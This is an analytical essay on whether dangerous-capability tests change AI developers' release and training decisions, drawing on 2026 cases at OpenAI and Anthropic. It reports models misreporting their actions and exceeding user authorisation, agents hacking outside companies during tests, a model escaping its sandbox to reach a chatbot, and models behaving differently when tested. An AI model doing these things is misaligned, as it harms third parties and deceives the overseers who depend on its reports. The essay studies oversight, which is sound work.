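Evaluators have a reason to test honestly because their reputations are at stake. An evaluator that approves a model shortly before it causes a disaster may never work again. Saurous's willingness to tell legislators about pressure from the companies also suggests that evaluators don't just tell clients what they want to hear. But concern for reputation doesn't guarantee honest testing. Arthur Andersen was one of the world's most respected accounting firms when it approved the accounts of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001.

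Public agencies also want to look competent. The Government Accountability Office could publish embarrassing results because it needed no favours from the developers. But an agency, like a doctor, gets more blame for missing a danger than for raising a false alarm. Private evaluators feel pressure in both directions, since developers would like a report that finds no problems, while journalists and donors may give more attention to a frightening one.

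### Where the comparison with medicine fails

Doctors screen millions of people, but there are only a few advanced AI models. German researchers tested nearly 1.5 million children for neuroblastoma and could count the cancers they caught and the ones they missed. If developers released ten major models a year and 1% were dangerous, about one dangerous model would appear in a decade. That is too few to learn from experience how often a test misses one.

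The stakes also differ from those in the earlier medical example, where it was worth treating anyone whose chance of disease exceeded 9.1%. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model does 1,000 times as much harm as holding back a safe one. A developer should then hold back any model with more than about a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. If 1% of models are dangerous, it should hold them all back unless a test can lower that chance below the threshold. A negative result on a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity lowers it only to 0.2%, so the test's decision value is zero. With the same specificity, sensitivity would have to exceed about 91% before a negative result could justify a release.

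These numbers are invented, but they show that high stakes don't always make a test worth having. This test fails because it misses too much, unlike the medical test, which raised too many false alarms. A developer that wants to release its model anyway could still show the negative result to a jury.

AI tests may miss dangers because a model, unlike a tumour, may respond differently when a task looks like a test, for instance because the setting is artificial. Good behaviour in the test may therefore not carry over to ordinary use. Developers can also train a model, deliberately or not, on tasks that resemble the tests. Either problem lowers sensitivity by an unknown amount, and evaluators cannot fix it just by repeating the same test.

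Screening trials can also count deaths, an endpoint that nearly everyone accepts. AI researchers can't release tested models in one world and untested models in another to compare the harm they do. So AI tests are unlikely to face anything like the trials that ended Japan's neuroblastoma programme, and a useless test could survive for lack of evidence against it. Researchers can still measure part of what matters by planting a known flaw in a model and seeing whether testers who don't know about it can find it. A developer or auditor that refused this kind of check would be trying to prevent evidence that could show its testing is useless.

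Finally, nobody believes that a dangerous-capability test saved their life, so AI testing has no equivalent of the popularity paradox that builds support for screening. That should make a useless AI test easier to abandon. But people harmed by a model that passed its tests may campaign for better tests, as Nancy Cappello did after a mammogram missed her cancer. California's November proposals, which followed a series of cyberattacks by AI agents, included more testing.

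## Whether AI test results have changed decisions

To judge whether a dangerous-capability test affected a developer's decisions, outsiders need to know what the developer had promised to do about a bad result, whether the result was a surprise, and what the developer then did. Before August 2026 there were few public cases to examine. Since then OpenAI has restricted one model and shelved another after its own tests, and Anthropic has postponed both launches and training.

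A developer that releases a model after testing it may still have taken the results into account, just as a mammogram can be useful even when the result is normal. The concern is a developer that would have released the model whatever the testers found.

### The sceptics' case and the replies to it

Some campaigners for AI regulation think outside testing does more harm than good. Before the events of August, they said that no outside evaluation had ever forced a company to block, postpone or restrict a model. They think such tests make sense only once a law forbids dangerous models, and that evaluators take up money and people that could go into campaigning for that law. They also think that if experts warn a technology could cause human extinction, its makers should have to show that it is safe, whereas evaluators let development continue until somebody shows that it is dangerous.

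Defenders of testing reply that legislators find it easier to require a test that already exists, and they compare AI with medicines. In 1962, after a public outcry over a drug disaster, Congress made American drug companies prove that new drugs work, not only that they are safe. It could give the job of checking that proof to an agency that earlier laws had built up. The audit laws in California and Illinois offer some support, since both rely on a profession of AI evaluators that barely existed a few years ago. But a law that requires a test may not require anyone to act on the result, and neither of those laws makes a release depend on the result.

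Other critics object to the developers' own reports, which in 2025 often gave test scores without explaining why the scores meant that a model was safe. For instance, OpenAI's o3 equalled or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, but OpenAI did not explain why this did not amount to a dangerous ability. Readers need to know what score would change a developer's conclusion if expert-level scores don't.

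The scores also depend heavily on how hard the testers try. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, then about 0.72 after recalculating to allow the model several attempts. On one set of research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from one of its models, while METR had got 0.51 from the same model, although Anthropic said the figures were not directly comparable. A developer that gives its model only one attempt, or poor tools, may conclude that the model lacks an ability that customers will soon discover.

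Test tasks are usually short and self-contained, so a model that beats experts on them may still be unable to carry out a long project in the real world. This could partly justify developers in setting a high threshold, but a developer that relies on this argument should publish it along with the threshold.

Leicht worries that people will take alarming test results less seriously each time a developer releases the model anyway and no disaster follows. He argues that if the results show that current models are seriously dangerous, evaluators should publicly demand that companies stop. If the results only show where the technology is heading, which was his view when o1 was new, he thinks publicizing them dramatically amounts to crying wolf.

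Leicht proposes that someone turn the results into a recommendation, ranging from "don't release this at all" to "release this with no limitations". The recommendation should also make clear whether the danger lies in the present model or in later ones. Evaluators rarely made such recommendations, partly because they require a judgement about acceptable risk as well as a measurement. Leicht suggests that a neutral body could make them instead. Judging by the Task Force's history, AI companies and politicians would soon fight over its membership.

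Anthropic strengthened the sceptics' case in February 2026 when it revised its safety policy. It dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for the change is that a careful company that pauses alone may let a less careful one overtake it. That may be right, but the change weakens the link between test results and action, because the same alarming result can now lead to a pause or not, depending on how far ahead Anthropic thinks it is. In August the company said its most capable models would not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

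### GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating

OpenAI had committed to how it would respond to the test results before it tested GPT-6 Astra. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, first published in December 2023, OpenAI does not release a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. If a model has "Critical" capability, OpenAI must also reduce that risk sufficiently during development. In cybersecurity, a model counts as Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

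OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI had reached this conclusion earlier that month, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. It had rated earlier models no higher than High. The company paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and extended its monitoring. It acted before it had proof of danger, which partly answers the complaint about the burden of proof, but it also decided for itself when Astra was safe enough to release.

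OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests that followed. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra might have seen some of the answers during training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer. OpenAI gave Astra a Critical rating on 1 September and began releasing it on 3 September, at first giving only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

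The rating therefore had real consequences, some of them burdensome. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may block legitimate work, including work that has nothing to do with cybersecurity. OpenAI estimated in August that its monitoring took computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models used. It could have chosen less burdensome measures if it had only wanted to look careful.

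The tests changed when and how OpenAI released Astra, but probably not whether it would. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) says the slowdown may be the first public example of a leading developer holding up a model over cybersecurity. It also reports that OpenAI had already said it would eventually release the model. OpenAI released it 27 days after the first warning. The tests still changed a decision, because restricting access is an action the 2023 framework allows for.

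The tests' influence on OpenAI's pause in training is harder to judge. In July, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not one of those agents. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives both the break-in and Astra's test results as reasons for slowing down, including a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models. But the company's September account says that the pause followed the break-in and was meant to make its training systems more secure. The break-in was probably the main reason for the pause. The tests had a clearer effect on monitoring. Once OpenAI suspected that Astra had Critical capability, it began monitoring all of the model's work with tools, instead of only its training and evaluation.

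All the evidence that OpenAI cites for the rating comes from tests it ran or commissioned. On 7 August it promised to work with government agencies and AI safety organisations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found in simulations that Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to attack the suppliers of a target's software without permission, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. But OpenAI does not say in any of its three posts that an outside evaluator changed a decision. The record therefore still contains no clear case of an outside evaluation holding back a model, although OpenAI may have received advice that it did not publish.

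### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI changed its plans more sharply at the end of September, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. It had planned to launch the model in October. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model sometimes misreported what it had done and went beyond what users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

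The tests seem to have exposed a trade-off, since a model that keeps going when a task gets hard may also keep going when it should stop and ask. OpenAI had wanted the new model to give up less easily on difficult tasks, and Jain said it had improved at this. OpenAI plans to train the underlying model further instead of launching it, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

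This is the best evidence so far that a planned test can stop a release, because OpenAI had a launch date and gave it up. The decision probably cost a lot of money. A commentator quoted by Willison (2026) points out that developers recover much of a model's high training cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so each week of delay reduces how much they recover. Anthropic launched a new model the day the news broke.

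OpenAI had other reasons to be careful that week, though. On 20 September a different OpenAI model, which was supposed to train without internet access, had found a way to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half more hours. The company then stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. That halt responded to a real incident, whereas the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra followed planned tests. Florida's attorney general was also asking a court to stop OpenAI releasing new models without outside checks, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. A launch that went wrong would have been unusually embarrassing, so shelving the model also helped protect the company from blame.

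Outsiders would need to know what score the model had to reach and how far short it fell to separate these motives, but the news reports give neither figure. If the required score was in place before the tests, the result probably decided the matter, but if OpenAI raised the requirement in September, the incidents and the publicity may have mattered more.

### Anthropic's delays

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model from November to January. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that developers need to slow down at this stage but that stopping altogether is neither feasible nor desirable. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports him as saying that no specific incident or concern prompted the delay. The delay may be a sensible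 precaution, but it is therefore not an example of a test result changing a decision.

Anthropic has also postponed some launches because its safeguards against misuse were not strong enough, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*. The postponements sound like a response to testing, but the article does not identify the tests or the models. Outside researchers may also have had some influence. A few weeks earlier METR, which had reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before. METR measured the speed of development rather than the danger of a particular model, and the news reports do not say that its findings led to the delay.

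These decisions weaken the claim that Anthropic will never slow down without a binding pledge. The company is moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work during the delay. It also plans to try waiting 14 days before it uses a new model to help build the next one. The wait could make its tests more useful for decisions, because a test finished after the model is in use can't prevent harm the model has already done.

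Announcing a delay doesn't always hurt a company, and it can bring rewards. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. This doesn't show that investors liked the delay, because the company had been on the stock market for less than two weeks and many things move a new share price.

Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he doesn't say what evidence would convince him. His proposals for legislation are more specific. They would block the training or release of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Such a law would restore the kind of condition Anthropic dropped in February. It would also apply to Anthropic's American competitors, which would remove much of the reason for dropping the condition, though Chinese developers would still not be covered.

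### Why a reassuring result may be weak evidence

A model that breaks into a well-protected computer during a test has shown that it can do so, but a failed attempt is weaker evidence, because the model might succeed at a different task or on another try. In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart set out assumptions that must hold before a reassuring result means much: testers must have thought of the ways the model could cause serious harm, chosen tasks that represent those dangers well, and drawn out the model's full ability. DeepMind's revised score shows that testers can easily get the last of these wrong.

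Some invented numbers show how quickly doubts about these assumptions add up. Suppose that 1% of new models are dangerous, and that when all three assumptions hold, a test catches 95% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If s is the share of dangerous models that the test catches, the chance that a model is dangerous after it passes is

**0.01 × (1 − s) / [0.01 × (1 − s) + 0.99 × 0.9]**

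If s is 95%, a model that passes has about a 0.06% chance of being dangerous. Suppose instead that each of the three assumptions has only an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, and that the test catches nothing if any of them is false. Then s falls to 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 49%, and the chance that a model is dangerous after passing rises to about 0.57%, roughly ten times as high. The developer in the earlier example should hold back any model with more than a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, so a pass would justify release if s is 95% but not if it is 49%.

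The break-in at Hugging Face shows how the first assumption can fail. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the model uses it considered riskiest, and did not monitor every test and training run in which a model could use tools. The attack came from inside one of those tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* describes similar incidents at other developers. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its models had hacked three organisations. Google reported in September, after questions from the Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May. The developers had been trying to measure whether their models could hack.

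OpenAI's later tests raise doubts about the second assumption. The company built decoy targets, based on the Hugging Face incident, to see whether a model facing a very hard task would attack the surrounding computer systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the decoys in 56% of tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did, which suggests that OpenAI's changes to training had worked. But the British institute found that Astra was more likely than Sol to make unauthorised attacks in a different simulation. Both findings can be true, because a model may have learned to avoid one kind of forbidden target and not another.

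A score of zero also doesn't rule out rare failures. If a model misbehaves in none of 100 independent tests, its true rate of misbehaviour could be as high as about 3%. At that rate, it would fail thousands of times if customers gave it hundreds of thousands of similar tasks. The real rate could be even higher if the model can recognise a decoy.

Refusals have a similar weakness. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick models into giving forbidden cybersecurity help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Attempts are not independent in practice, and OpenAI has further safeguards that look for misuse across conversations. Still, a good score on one layer of protection isn't enough to establish whether a model is safe to release.

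### Checks an outsider could apply

An outsider can start by asking whether the developer published its threshold, and what it would do on reaching it, before the test. Most of the decisions of 2026 do poorly on this check:

| Decision | What prompted it | Published threshold and response? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Astra | Internal tests | Yes, in general terms |
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | Mainly the Hugging Face break-in | None cited for a break-in |
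| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests | No figure reported |
| OpenAI halts work on its most capable models | A model's escape on 20 September | None cited |
| Anthropic postpones launches | Weak safeguards against misuse | Not reported |
| Anthropic delays initial training | No specific finding | No |

Even the commitment behind the Astra restrictions leaves a lot to OpenAI's judgement. A group of its own leaders advises on whether safeguards have "sufficiently" reduced the risk. A commitment is easier to check if it names a measurable result, an action and a person outside the company who confirms the action took place. Anthropic could make such a commitment now. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company says it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. If Anthropic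 published what would satisfy it, outsiders could tell in January whether it had kept its word.

Developers may need to revise their thresholds as they learn more. OpenAI is already rewriting its framework now that Astra has reached the top level for cybersecurity, and so far it has mostly added requirements. But if a developer relaxes a threshold just as a model reaches it, the test no longer affects the decision. A developer that does this should publish the old and new versions together and explain the change before it announces the result.

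The developer should also report what each test changed. For every important test, it could list the result staff expected, the results that would have changed the plan, the actual result and the action taken. Many entries would read "no change", which is fine if a different result would have led to a different action. If the developer can't name such a result for any of its tests, it is probably testing to protect itself from blame. The reports would also include changes that caused no delay, such as a fault staff found early and corrected in training. A company could still invent its expectations afterwards, so it would need to give them to an outside evaluator before testing began.

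Developers should drop tests that can no longer affect a decision. Once models routinely score 100% on a test like ExploitBench, developers can't use it to tell which model is more dangerous, and OpenAI was right to build a harder one. An easy test can still be worth repeating if a failure would stop the release. OpenAI, for example, reruns old tricks against new models to check that its defences still hold. A developer might also drop a test because the results had become embarrassing, so it should publish its reasons and say what replaced the test.
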